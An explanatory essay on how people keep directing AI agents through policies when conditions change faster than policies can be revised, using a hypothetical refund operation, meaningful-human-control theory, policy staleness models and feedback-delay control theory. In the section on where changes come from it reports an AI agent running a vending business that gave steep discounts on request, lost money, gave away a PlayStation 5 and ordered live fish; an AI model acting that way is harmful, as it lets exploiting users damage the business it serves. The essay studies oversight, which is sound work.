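# Human direction of AI operations that change faster than policies can be revised

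## Directing an operation through policy rather than case by case

Companies and public bodies increasingly direct AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) by writing instructions for a kind of case and leaving the individual cases to the agents. Tax offices, insurers and armies have long worked this way, with junior staff applying standing instructions. But AI agents can make thousands of decisions before a committee has met once, and the conditions that made an instruction sensible can change in the meantime. Whether people still direct the work between revisions depends partly on how control systems and institutions behave when corrections arrive late, and partly on the philosophical question of what it takes for an action to count as carrying out somebody's will.

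In a hypothetical example, a retailer's AI agents settle 50,000 refund requests a day under a policy written by its managers. The agents refund faulty items in full within 60 days of delivery, ask for a photograph when a claim exceeds $50, refuse refunds for worn clothing, and pass any claim above $1,000 to staff. The managers review the policy every 90 days, and the new policy takes effect 14 days after they gather the evidence for it. Between reviews, the agents settle 4.5 million requests, nearly all without any manager seeing them.

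An operation is a continuing body of work made up of many similar decisions, such as handling refunds at the retailer or running a long series of research jobs. A policy is a standing instruction that settles in advance how to handle a class of cases. Under policy-level direction, people set and revise the policy, and agents decide the cases. Under decision-level direction, people make or approve each decision. The retailer uses policy-level direction for almost everything and decision-level direction for claims above $1,000. It could hardly have people decide every claim. At three minutes each, 50,000 requests take 2,500 hours, so the retailer would need more than 300 full-time clerks. A clerk with three minutes per case and a recommendation already on the screen may also well just press "approve".

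### How much work agents already do

The best figures come from AI companies describing their own research departments, so they are self-reported and come from an unusual kind of workplace. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. An automated monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. That is about 32 million a day, around 650 times the invented retailer's load, although a logged decision (running one command, say) is probably much smaller than a refund. Anthropic also rated Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

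Later figures from OpenAI, which measure agents' running time rather than their useful output, point the same way. Until June 2026 its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight running hours each, for every workday of human labour. By November the figure had reached 5.7, though this may not be in the same unit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives it per workday of human labour, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives it per researcher per calendar day. If Infobae has the unit right, the figure counts weekends too, so the ratio to human working days is higher than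 5.7.

In OpenAI's September account, people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. They also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a 35% rate of unaided success on tasks of that length, up from 13% in March. Pistillo and colleagues divide delegation into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. They find that delegation of decisions is the least advanced, with people still choosing the general direction and making the consequential go/no-go decisions.

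Much of this is not strictly policy-level direction. A researcher who asks an agent to speed up a training script is directing one job rather than setting a rule for a class of jobs. A project described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closer. People gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety (whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one) and a rubric for scoring the results. The agents then designed every experiment themselves, over 800 cumulative hours, and recovered 97% of the performance gap measured under the rubric. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it is weak evidence of the research's quality, but the division of labour was clear. The people decided in advance what would count as a good experiment instead of judging each one, and Anthropic says that setting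 the direction was their only meaningful role.

### Why people make policies at all

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of policies in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). On his view, an intention differs from a desire because it settles what to do. A woman who wants both to visit Lisbon and to save money has conflicting desires. Once she intends to go, she stops weighing them and starts looking at flights, and she will reconsider only if something important turns up. A policy is an intention with a general content, such as fastening one's seat belt whenever one drives. Someone with this policy fastens her seat belt when she notices that she is about to drive, without considering each time whether she should.

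Bratman gives two reasons why people need such intentions. They have limited time and attention for deliberation, often least of all when they must act. They also have to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own later ones, which is hard if every choice stays open until the last minute. A policy meets both needs only if its owner rarely reconsiders it, so she will sometimes follow it when she would have done better to think again. Bratman considers this reasonable as long as her habits of reconsidering and not reconsidering serve her well overall.

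Both needs are greater in an organisation. Few people understand the retailer's margins, its legal duties and the tricks of professional fraudsters, and they cannot handle every complaint about a broken kettle. Customers want to know before they buy what will happen if the kettle breaks, and they expect the same answer as anyone else with the same complaint. A written policy applies the judgement of a few people to a very large number of cases and makes the outcome predictable for everyone else.

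Bratman's individual can usually make exceptions to a personal policy, because the same person holds the policy and handles the cases. A man who doesn't take work calls at dinner can take one when a colleague is in hospital and still have the policy the next evening. At the retailer, however, managers hold the policy and agents handle the cases. An agent may notice that a request is odd, but whether it makes an exception, applies the rule anyway or asks a member of staff depends on what the managers provided for beforehand.

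### Meaningful human control

Bratman's account explains what a policy is for, but not when the person who set it remains in control of what other people or machines do under it. The most developed answer grew out of the dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. Critics feared that such weapons would fail to tell civilians from combatants, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for wrongful killings. From about 2014, campaigners, lawyers and governments came to support a principle of "meaningful human control", that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so morally responsible for them.

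The principle won wide agreement, partly because nobody had said exactly what it required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aimed to supply a theory of it. The existing dispute was in effect between decision-level and policy-level direction. Peter Asaro, among others, held that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to launch each attack. Roorda held that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon, even when no human takes part in the attack itself.

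Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time. Human presence also does not guarantee control, since somebody who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is part of the process but has almost no influence over it. They do not share Roorda's confidence in existing procedures, because a commander may follow every step and still not understand what the weapon can do.

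Conventional air operations are already closer to Roorda's picture than to Asaro's. *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) retells a case from Ekelhof's research in which a pilot bombs a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Planners have already fixed the coordinates, chosen the munitions and estimated the harm to bystanders, and military and legal experts have vetted the target. The pilot never sees the target. The onboard computer suggests when to release the bomb, and satellite guidance steers it to the compound. A human still makes the near-time decision, but hardly anything of moral weight depends on it. Umbrello concludes that control lies with the organisation that planned the strike, and that people can give up direct operational control of a system while keeping global control over it.

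That seems right about this case, but the compound does not move. Umbrello notes that briefings carry less detail when the target is dynamic. The example shows that people can exercise control through a plan made earlier, but not that they keep that control when the facts change after the planning is done.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory borrows from the philosophy of moral responsibility, particularly John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's idea of guidance control (1998). For Fischer and Ravizza, whether a person is responsible for an action depends on the process in her that produced it. First, that process must respond to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, it would lead her to recognise the reason and act on it across a sufficiently wide range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street in need of help may fully accept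 that he ought to go out, yet stay inside because his phobia prevents him from acting on that reason. Second, the process must be the person's own, which means she has taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for example, cannot afterwards disclaim responsibility for the result.

If people act through an autonomous system, the system is part of the process that produces their action, so the same two demands can apply to the people and machines together.

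The first demand becomes the *tracking* condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their sense of "respond" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge: if the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently in the way those reasons require, and if the people's reasons had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. A system can therefore produce good results and still fail the condition. Their example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error on new photographs of the usual kind, but relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

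Two features of the condition matter for direction through policy. First, the reasons that count can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as operators, and they can be distal (remote and general, like keeping customers' trust) as well as proximal (close to the act and simple, like refunding this kettle). Second, the condition can be met to different degrees, so somebody has to make a moral as well as a technical judgement about how much responsiveness is enough for the purpose at hand.

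The second demand becomes the *tracing* condition, which requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits very well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets the condition, because the two kinds of understanding are held by different people.

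Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control, but satisfying them does not make the result good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both, which is why she is culpable.

### The retailer in calm conditions

Suppose that little changes at the retailer over the 90 days. Customers send in the same mix of complaints as when the managers wrote the policy. The products, couriers and laws stay the same, and fraudsters don't come up with new methods.

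Tracing then depends largely on staffing. The head of refunds has read the test results and knows, for example, that the agents are poor at judging damage to jewellery from photographs. She also knows that an angry customer or a regulator will bring complaints to her. If only the software supplier's engineers knew about the jewellery, and only she expected the complaints, the retailer would have the same gap as the one between the programmers and the commanders. Because she knows about the weakness, she can also send jewellery claims to staff, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they cannot deal safely with cyclists.

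Tracking takes more checking, because an operation can produce the right refunds for the wrong reasons. For example, the agents might learn to approve claims written in fluent, polite English because most of the honest claims in the test data read that way. The totals might look fine for months, but the agents would refuse honest customers who write badly, which the managers never wanted.

Suppose instead that the agents attend to the right things. If the kettle had arrived intact, or the customer had claimed on day 61, the agent would have refused the refund. The agents will still make some mistakes, and at this scale even a 1% error rate means 500 wrong answers a day, so the managers have to decide whether they can accept that. If they can, then a manager who looked at nearly any of the 4.5 million refunds would recognise the answer as the one she meant the policy to give, and in that sense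 she directed it even though she had never heard of it. Having a clerk approve each refund would not make the outcomes fit her reasons any better, and a tired clerk might make them fit worse.

The other half of the tracking condition is that the agents' actions respond to the managers' own reasons. If the managers had wanted to be more generous, they would have written a more generous policy, and the agents would have followed it. This response is slow because a change in what the managers want reaches the agents only through the review. In calm conditions the delay does no harm, because neither the managers' wishes nor the facts that shaped them change between week one and week twelve.

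## How fast agents act, how fast conditions change, how long revision takes

Once conditions change, how much goes wrong at the retailer depends on three quantities that are often grouped together as "machine speed": how fast agents act, how fast conditions change, and how long revision takes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), uses the phrase for failures that spread through a system of agents faster than a human can step in. This use covers how fast agents act and how fast people can stop them, but not whether the agents' policy has gone out of date.

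The action rate is the number of decisions the agents make per unit of time, which is 50,000 a day at the retailer. The change rate is how often conditions change enough that the current policy produces wrong answers. A new courier with the same delivery times doesn't count, but a new way of faking photographs of broken crockery does. The revision lag is the time from such a change until a corrected policy is in force. Under the retailer's 90-day reviews, a change that comes just before the managers gather evidence goes uncorrected for 14 days, the time a new policy needs to take effect. A change that comes just after they gather evidence goes uncorrected for 104 days. The average lag is 59 days.

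Replacing clerks with agents speeds up actions, but it doesn't necessarily affect how fast conditions change or how long policies take to revise. For instance, Anthropic logged a billion agent decisions in a month, but that count doesn't measure how often its research priorities needed to change.

### Fast work under stable conditions, slow work under changing ones

A traffic signal with a 90-second cycle completes 960 cycles a day, or more than a million in three years. The first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced, advised engineers to review signal timings only every three to five years. It gave reasons for an earlier review, such as traffic growing by 5 to 10% or falling by 10 to 15%, a larger share of trucks, or new housing or shops nearby, but the number of cycles completed was not one of them. Some agencies found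 that signals which at first needed new timings every three years could go five once the neighbourhood was changing less, even though the lights changed as often as before.

The right interval between retimings is harder to predict than this suggests. Swayampakala and Graham, whose work appears in FHWA's *Arterial Management Program*, weighed the time drivers would save against the cost of retiming and recommended 24 to 30 months. Their results varied widely between locations and showed no visible pattern across different rates of change in traffic volume. Volume may be too crude a measure of whether a timing plan still suits a junction.

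Doctors still treated patients one at a time during the pandemic, but what they knew about COVID-19 changed quickly. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations that England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published or updated between March 2020 and August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days before NICE updated or withdrew it, and the median recommendation about drugs lasted 335 days. An earlier study of NICE's ordinary clinical guidelines had found a median life of 60 months.

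The comparison is a little unfair, because the 60-month figure refers to whole guidelines, while some of the COVID-19 updates only fixed links or wording. NICE was also searching for new evidence every week, so it caught changes that it might have missed for years in a less active field. But the gap is large, especially for drugs, and how fast doctors write prescriptions does not explain it.

### How much of the time a policy fits

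A small model shows how the change rate and the revision lag combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not a forecast for any real operation. Suppose that changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day, that managers gather evidence every T days, and that each new policy takes effect d days later. At the retailer, the policy based on evidence from day 0 is in force from day 14 to day 104. On any day t in that period, it still fits only if nothing has changed since day 0, and the chance of that is e^(−λt). The average of this chance over the T days in force is the share of time that the policy fits:

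e^(−λd) × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The factor e^(−λd) comes from the delay in putting a policy into effect, and the rest of the expression comes from the wait between reviews. The action rate does not appear in it.

The retailer's policy fits about 97% of the time if conditions change once in five years. If they change once a month, the policy has a 63% chance of fitting on the day it takes effect and a 3% chance on its last day, for an average of about 20%.

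| Average time between changes | Review every 90 days, 14 days to take effect | Review every 30 days, 14 days to take effect | Review every 30 days, 1 day to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| One year | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| Three months | 55% | 73% | 84% |
| One month | 20% | 40% | 62% |

Reviewing a policy more often achieves little by itself if each new policy still takes two weeks to arrive. Even managers who reviewed the policy continuously could not get above 63% with monthly changes and a 14-day delay.

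NICE changed or withdrew each of its drug recommendations about once every 515 days on average, and took about 23 days from the first sign of a problem to publish the change. In a rough model based on these figures, a recommendation is up to date about 95% of the time with weekly searches, and about 26% of the time with one search every five years. Both estimates are probably too low, because a recommendation with a broken link counts as out of date even though its advice is still good.

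Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, derived the same formula without the delay d to work out how often a search engine should revisit web pages to keep its copies up to date. They also checked the assumption of random changes against more than four months of data from 270 websites and report that it describes real pages well, though refund policies may change differently.

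One of their surprising results is that it can be a mistake to revisit the fastest-changing pages most often. Suppose the retailer can carry out eight reviews a year for two rules. Changing conditions make one rule out of date twice a year and the other, which depends on rivals' prices, 100 times a year. If managers split the reviews equally and new versions take effect at once, the slow-changing rule fits 79% of the time and the fast-changing one 4%. If they divide the reviews in proportion to the changes, each rule fits only about 8% of the time. Eight reviews a year are far too few for the fast-changing rule, so giving it most of them helps it only slightly and leaves the other rule out of date most of the time.

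Reviews also cost money. *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost*, a 2010 paper on cached web content, proves that when changes are random and each refresh has a fixed cost, exactly one refresh interval minimises the long-run average cost. Managers who review more often than that spend more on the extra reviews than the added freshness is worth to them.

### When a change spoils only part of the policy

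The model assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady average rate, that managers never call an early review, and that each new policy is right for the conditions they observed. Above all, it assumes that every change makes the policy useless until the next revision, which usually greatly overstates the damage.

The flu vaccine is a good example of slow action under changing conditions, since most people get at most one dose a year and the World Health Organization recommends the strains before the season begins. In 2025 the H3N2 flu virus changed markedly after the WHO had recommended strains for the northern winter. In laboratory tests, ferret antibodies raised against the vaccine strains reacted less to the new variant. Vaccination was still worthwhile, even though the choice of strains was out of date. *Early influenza virus characterisation and vaccine effectiveness in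 England in autumn 2025* puts protection against emergency visits and hospital admissions at 72–75% in children and adolescents and 32–39% in adults, within the typical ranges. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance*, which covers 19 European countries, gives 25–45% for all ages against influenza A, similar to other seasons.

The retailer's 20% is likewise the share of time when no change is awaiting correction, not the share of refunds that agents handle correctly. Suppose each monthly change affects a different 2% of refunds. With an average lag of 59 days, about two changes are awaiting correction at any moment, so the agents handle about 4% of refunds wrongly. Whether a manager can reasonably tolerate that depends on how much the wrong refunds cost.

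### What the action rate does to the damage

The action rate matters for that cost. Until a correction takes effect,

harm = action rate × share of cases affected × harm per case × lag

Suppose a new fraud affects 2% of refunds at $40 each. The agents then pay 1,000 fraudulent claims a day, which costs $40,000 a day and about $2.4 million over the average lag of 59 days. If the fraud begins just after the managers have gathered their evidence, the loss reaches about $4.2 million. At a shop where clerks settle 500 requests a day under the same policy, the fraud costs $400 a day, or about $24,000 over 59 days. The agents' losses are 100 times larger, even though the policy is out of date for just as long and fails in the same share of cases at both.

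The formula uses the number of decisions, regardless of who makes them. If three hundred clerks settled 50,000 requests a day and all fell for the fraud, they would lose as much as the agents. But they probably wouldn't all fall for it. Reid and colleagues point out that agents started from a single specification can all share one flaw, which is less likely among employees who think independently. Some clerks would notice that they had seen the same cracked vase before and refuse the claim. The share of cases affected may therefore be smaller when people carry out the same policy.

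High volume does make a change easier to see. Suppose claims for broken crockery used to make up 5% of requests and the fraud has pushed them to 7%. At 50,000 requests a day, about an hour's data is enough to rule out chance fairly confidently, while at 500 a day it takes about four days. The retailer benefits only if somebody is counting crockery claims, and the managers still have to work out a better rule. They may be able to suspend crockery refunds in the meantime, so the stopping lag (the time from a harmful action to people halting it) can be much shorter than the revision lag.

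### Where the changes come from

Treating the change rate as a fixed number hides an important difference between kinds of change. Some changes come from outside the operation. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists economic cycles, regulation and demographic change among the reasons models used in lending, fraud detection and healthcare become less reliable. The retailer can't prevent a new consumer law, but a law usually has a starting date, so if managers prepare, the new policy can take effect the same day with no lag. A recession or a new virus comes with less warning.

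Agents also cause some changes themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in the company's office. Claude found popular drinks and adjusted its stock well enough, but it gave steep discounts when employees asked and did not recognise that they were exploiting its prices. By the end of the month it had lost money. This happened without any outside event, because customers could see how Claude responded to them.

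Customers could learn about the refund agents in the same way. Once they notice that the agents ask for a photograph only for claims above $50, dishonest customers will claim $49. An agent that answers immediately also lets a fraudster try dozens of stories in an afternoon. Here a higher action rate can raise the change rate, so the two rates are not always independent.

Other companies' agents can respond even faster. If the retailer's agents begin offering a more generous refund to win customers, a rival's agents might match it the same day, and the retailer would be paying for refunds that no longer attract customers. Customers may also use their own agents, which Reid and colleagues say is starting to happen in customer-facing services. A policy that is affordable because few people bother to claim for a $6 mug would become expensive if software claimed for every mug. When each side keeps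 adjusting to the other, a late correction can make matters worse, a problem studied in control theory.

Finally, the agents themselves may change, since an update to the underlying model can alter how they apply the same policy. One version might reject a dress with a missing label as "worn clothing", while the next refunds it. A shop with many clerks replaces them gradually, but an update can reach every agent overnight. The managers can test the update on old requests first if the software supplier tells them it is coming.

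Improvements in an AI system may not carry over to new conditions. When Anthropic repeated the vending-machine experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO", results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, however, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These are anecdotes about one small business, and the losses were trivial, but Gardhouse and colleagues use them to question an assumption they find in the European Union's AI Act, that the risks of an AI system stay fairly stable after its release.

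### What happened to models left unchanged

Hospitals provide better measurements because they record both predictions and outcomes. Like an unrevised policy, a predictive model that nobody updates applies conclusions from past cases to new ones. But the model is less flexible than an agent that can read an unusual complaint, so its decline in accuracy is only indirect evidence about policies for agents.

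In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. The systems predicted patients' deterioration, sepsis, a diagnosis, and bad outcomes after a scan. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. Kopanitsa compared their results before deployment, in the first six months, and after that.

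One measure was AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It fell from 0.82 to 0.78 for deterioration, from 0.80 to 0.75 for sepsis, from 0.84 to 0.82 for the diagnostic system and from 0.86 to 0.79 for scans. The declines are modest, and the diagnostic system's is within the margin of error.

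Calibration worsened earlier. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A standard measure of this, the calibration slope, should be close to 1. For sepsis, the slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in the first six months and later reached 0.69. In those first six months AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. But the predicted risks were wrong, and staff use a fixed risk threshold to decide when to act. Managers who monitored only AUROC would have found the problem late.

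The worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing and delayed data than with changes in the patients' demographics, but the study cannot show that the data problems caused it. The study also has a single author, covers one organisation and does not identify the systems, so other researchers would struggle to check it.

The retailer's 14 days also leave out the time needed to confirm outcomes, which can be long in the hospital data. Staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had deteriorated, but a confirmed diagnosis took two to eight weeks. If the retailer also needed eight weeks to learn which claims were fraudulent, its evidence would be 56 days old at each review, and d would in effect be 70 days. With one change a month, the policy would then fit about 3% of the time instead of 20%.

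Model performance does not always decline over time. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals and tested them on later records, up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between years, even during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but not enough to make the models less useful for decisions. The tests used stored records rather than live predictions, so they may have avoided the missing and late data that Kopanitsa observed. The paper also cites a hospital that shut down its sepsis model after alerts more than doubled during COVID-19.

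Revising a model helps only up to a point. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replayed six years of emergency admissions. Retraining the model every half-year gave an average AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.875 for a model that was never retrained. Retraining every quarter did no better, at 0.892, presumably because too little had changed in three months for the model to learn from.

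The results are less encouraging for fraud, which is closest to the retailer's problem. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud-detection models over four successive periods. The unrevised model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Part of the fall may be because fraud became rarer, which tends to lower the share of correct alarms. Retrained models scored 6.4 to 9.5% higher than the unrevised one, but they also got worse from one period to the next. Revision did not fully restore the fit, contrary to the staleness model's assumption.

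## What delay does to a feedback loop

The staleness model assumed that every revision is right for the conditions the managers observed. If those conditions have passed, the revision can itself do harm. Suppose a batch of faulty toasters pushes refund spending over budget in January. The managers see the January figures in March and tighten the policy, but by then customers have returned the last of the toasters. The tighter policy saves little and turns away people with honest complaints about other things. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, has exact results on when late corrections make things worse.

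A feedback controller repeatedly measures some quantity, compares it with a target, and makes a correction that depends on the gap, which engineers call the error. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room. It works without information about why the room is cold, since the same heating can make up for an open window or a frosty night. The retailer's managers do something similar when they look at refund spending, complaints and fraud and adjust the policy, but they do it only about four times a year and with old figures.

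### Why late corrections overshoot

Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, explains the problem using the example of a shower whose hot water takes time to travel through the pipes. The person under it feels cold and turns up the heat. Nothing happens, so he turns it up further. When the hot water arrives, it is far too hot, so he turns it down, again too far. Each time, he adjusts the tap to suit the water he feels, without accounting for the water already on its way.

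The simplest equation for this is

dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ)

Here x is the error, dx/dt is how fast it is changing, and τ (tau) is the age of the measurement used for the correction. The correction rate k sets how strongly the controller responds to the error. With k = 0.5 a month, managers who see refund spending two percentage points over target tighten the policy enough to cut it by one point a month.

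Suppose the target is 10% of sales, spending is 12%, and the managers' figures are two months old, close to the retailer's average lag of 59 days. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the managers adjust the policy continuously. At k = 0.5, spending reaches the target after two months. But the figures still show 12%, so the managers keep tightening the policy, and after four months spending is down to 9%. They then loosen it for too long, and spending rises to about 10.5% in the ninth month before the swings die away.

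Managers who correct more strongly do worse. At k = 1, spending drops to 7% after three months, rises above 14% in the seventh, and keeps swinging more widely. Managers who correct at only 0.18 a month bring spending down without overshooting, to about 10.3% after six months.

The outcome depends on the product kτ. According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020), the error shrinks smoothly to zero if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the error overshoots zero but eventually settles, and above π/2 the swings grow without limit. With a two-month delay, k must stay below about 0.79 a month for stability and at or below about 0.18 a month to avoid overshoot.

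Both thresholds come from trying a solution of the form e^(zt), which turns the equation into z = −k·e^(−zτ). A smooth return needs a real, negative z. Writing y for −zτ gives y·e^(−y) = kτ. Since y·e^(−y) never exceeds 1/e, no smooth solution exists when kτ is larger than 1/e. At the edge of stability, the error swings without growing or shrinking. This first happens when kτ = π/2 and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so a two-month delay produces an eight-month cycle. The correction is then strongest just as the error passes through zero, and it pushes the error equally far to the other side.

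The longer the delay, the more gently a controller has to correct. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, plots the same trade-off from the other direction: the stronger the correction, the smaller the lag that destabilises it. Managers who want quick results therefore need fresh figures, and with old ones their impatience can cause the very swings they are trying to remove. (Milton Friedman made a related argument about late economic policy.)

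Real managers act on figures of different ages, perhaps combining last week's complaints with an audit from the spring. Bernard and Crauste (2014), in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay*, prove that a loop that always draws on such a mixture is stable whenever it would be stable with one fixed delay equal to the average. Periodic reviews differ because all the evidence ages together until the next review. If managers set the pace of tightening from one snapshot every 90 days, and the new pace takes effect 14 days later, the limits are about 0.17 a month for a smooth return and 0.97 a month for stability, close to those for a fixed two-month delay.

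### Errors that fade and errors that grow

In the shower equation, an error stays the same size until somebody corrects it. Many errors don't. Complaints about the faulty toasters fade as the batch runs out, while a trick for faking photographs spreads as fraudsters tell each other about it. An extra term covers both:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

The error grows by itself if *a* is positive and fades if *a* is negative. *Variable-delay feedback control of unstable steady states in retarded time-delayed systems* (2010) shows that a loop with a fading error settles at any delay, provided that the correction is weaker than the fading. If the excess would shrink at a rate of 0.3 a month on its own, managers can safely do nothing or correct it at a rate below 0.3 a month without setting off growing swings, however old their figures are.

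Growing errors are harder. The correction rate k has to exceed the growth rate a, or the error outruns the correction, but a larger k also makes the delay more dangerous. For a given k, the delay must be shorter than

arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

This critical delay increases towards 1/a, without reaching it, as k falls towards a. Proportional correction (correction in proportion to the observed error) can therefore succeed only if aτ < 1. *Stability region and critical delay* (2021) restates a theorem by Hayes that implies the same limit.

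The delay must be less than about 1.44 times the error's doubling time. That is about ten days for an error that doubles weekly, and just under an hour and a half for one that doubles hourly. With a delay at this limit, the error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, before the controller can react to it.

Even within the limit, the managers may have little room for misjudgement. If the fake photographs double every week and the managers respond after five days, they can correct at anything from 1 to about 2.5 times the growth rate. If they respond after nine days, the range narrows to between 1 and about 1.18 times. They are unlikely to know the growth rate that precisely for a fraud they have only just discovered.

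The retailer's average lag of 59 days far exceeds the limit. In that time, fraud that doubled every week would grow by a factor of about 340. The equation describes only the early stage of growth, however, and willing fraudsters or crockery would run out long before then. The managers could also suspend crockery refunds or set up an automatic halt instead of making a proportional correction.

### What prediction adds

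A person who knows her shower well remembers that she has already turned the tap and waits for the water to arrive before turning it again. Engineers give controllers a similar ability with a Smith predictor, which Frank presents as one way to compensate for a delay. The controller uses a model of the system to forecast the effect of each correction, and bases the next correction on that forecast instead of the old measurement. When the real measurement arrives, the controller compares it with the model's prediction for that moment and corrects for the difference.

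In the example with k = 0.5, the managers would have subtracted the effects of tightening that was already in force but not yet reflected in their figures. With an accurate model, they could have stopped at 10%. They would still have learned about the next batch of faulty toasters two months late, because a model of the refund policy cannot predict manufacturing faults.

If errors grow by themselves, even a perfect model doesn't remove the problem of delay, because the controller still has to know the system's current state. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) demonstrates this with a person balancing a stick upright on one hand. The stick falls faster the further it leans, and the person sees it with a delay of about 0.3 seconds. Whatever strategy the brain uses, it must amplify measurement errors at some frequency by at least e^(aτ), the factor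 by which a lean growing at rate a increases during the delay τ. This minimum is 2.6 for a stick about 1.5 metres long and 6.7 for one a quarter as long, which falls faster.

These figures assume that the person looks near the top of the stick. Balancing is even harder for someone who looks lower down and can't see the top, although the delay is the same. Similarly, managers' choice of what to measure may matter as much as the timing.

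For weekly doubling and a 20-day delay, the factor is about seven, so an inaccurate count of fraudulent claims could lead to a very inaccurate correction. The managers may not know the delay exactly either. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proves that no linear controller with fixed settings, however elaborate, can cope with every delay from zero up to 2/a, which is 20 days for weekly doubling. This is twice the limit for proportional correction, so a better controller can tolerate longer delays. But Middleton and Miller warn that controllers that come close to this limit may be fragile in other ways. Controllers whose settings vary over time can in theory tolerate delays beyond it.

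A model can also stop matching the system. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) simulates a controller that keeps a system almost exactly on target, then adds a slow motor between the two. The controller's settings stay the same, but its corrections start to amplify the swings. An operation could go wrong in the same way if legal approval slowed from two days to a month and a procedure that had worked before stayed unchanged.

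Van Beers and colleagues also flew small drones with damaged propellers. At 10% damage, a drone followed its course nearly as well as an undamaged one, although it was closer to losing control. Drones sometimes lost control at 15% damage in demanding flights, and consistently did so near 30%. The warning sign was that each rotor speed reading became more like the one before, because the drone was recovering more slowly from small disturbances. Managers might look for something similar, such as refund spending that takes longer to settle after each shock. This would be harder to detect with quarterly reviews, which produce four readings a year, than in the drone tests, which produced 500 a second.

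### How often managers have to look

To follow something that rises and falls, a controller has to measure it at least twice per cycle. The controller therefore can't follow disturbances faster than half the review frequency, a limit engineers call the Nyquist frequency. With reviews every 90 days, the shortest cycle the managers can follow lasts 180 days.

Faster cycles can also mislead managers. Suppose that the number of false claims rises and falls every 100 days, and the managers look at one day's claims every 90 days. Each snapshot comes a tenth of a cycle earlier in the pattern than the last, so ten snapshots make the pattern look like a slow rise and fall over 900 days. The managers might tighten the policy for more than a year in response to a trend that doesn't exist, while the real cycle goes through several peaks and troughs.

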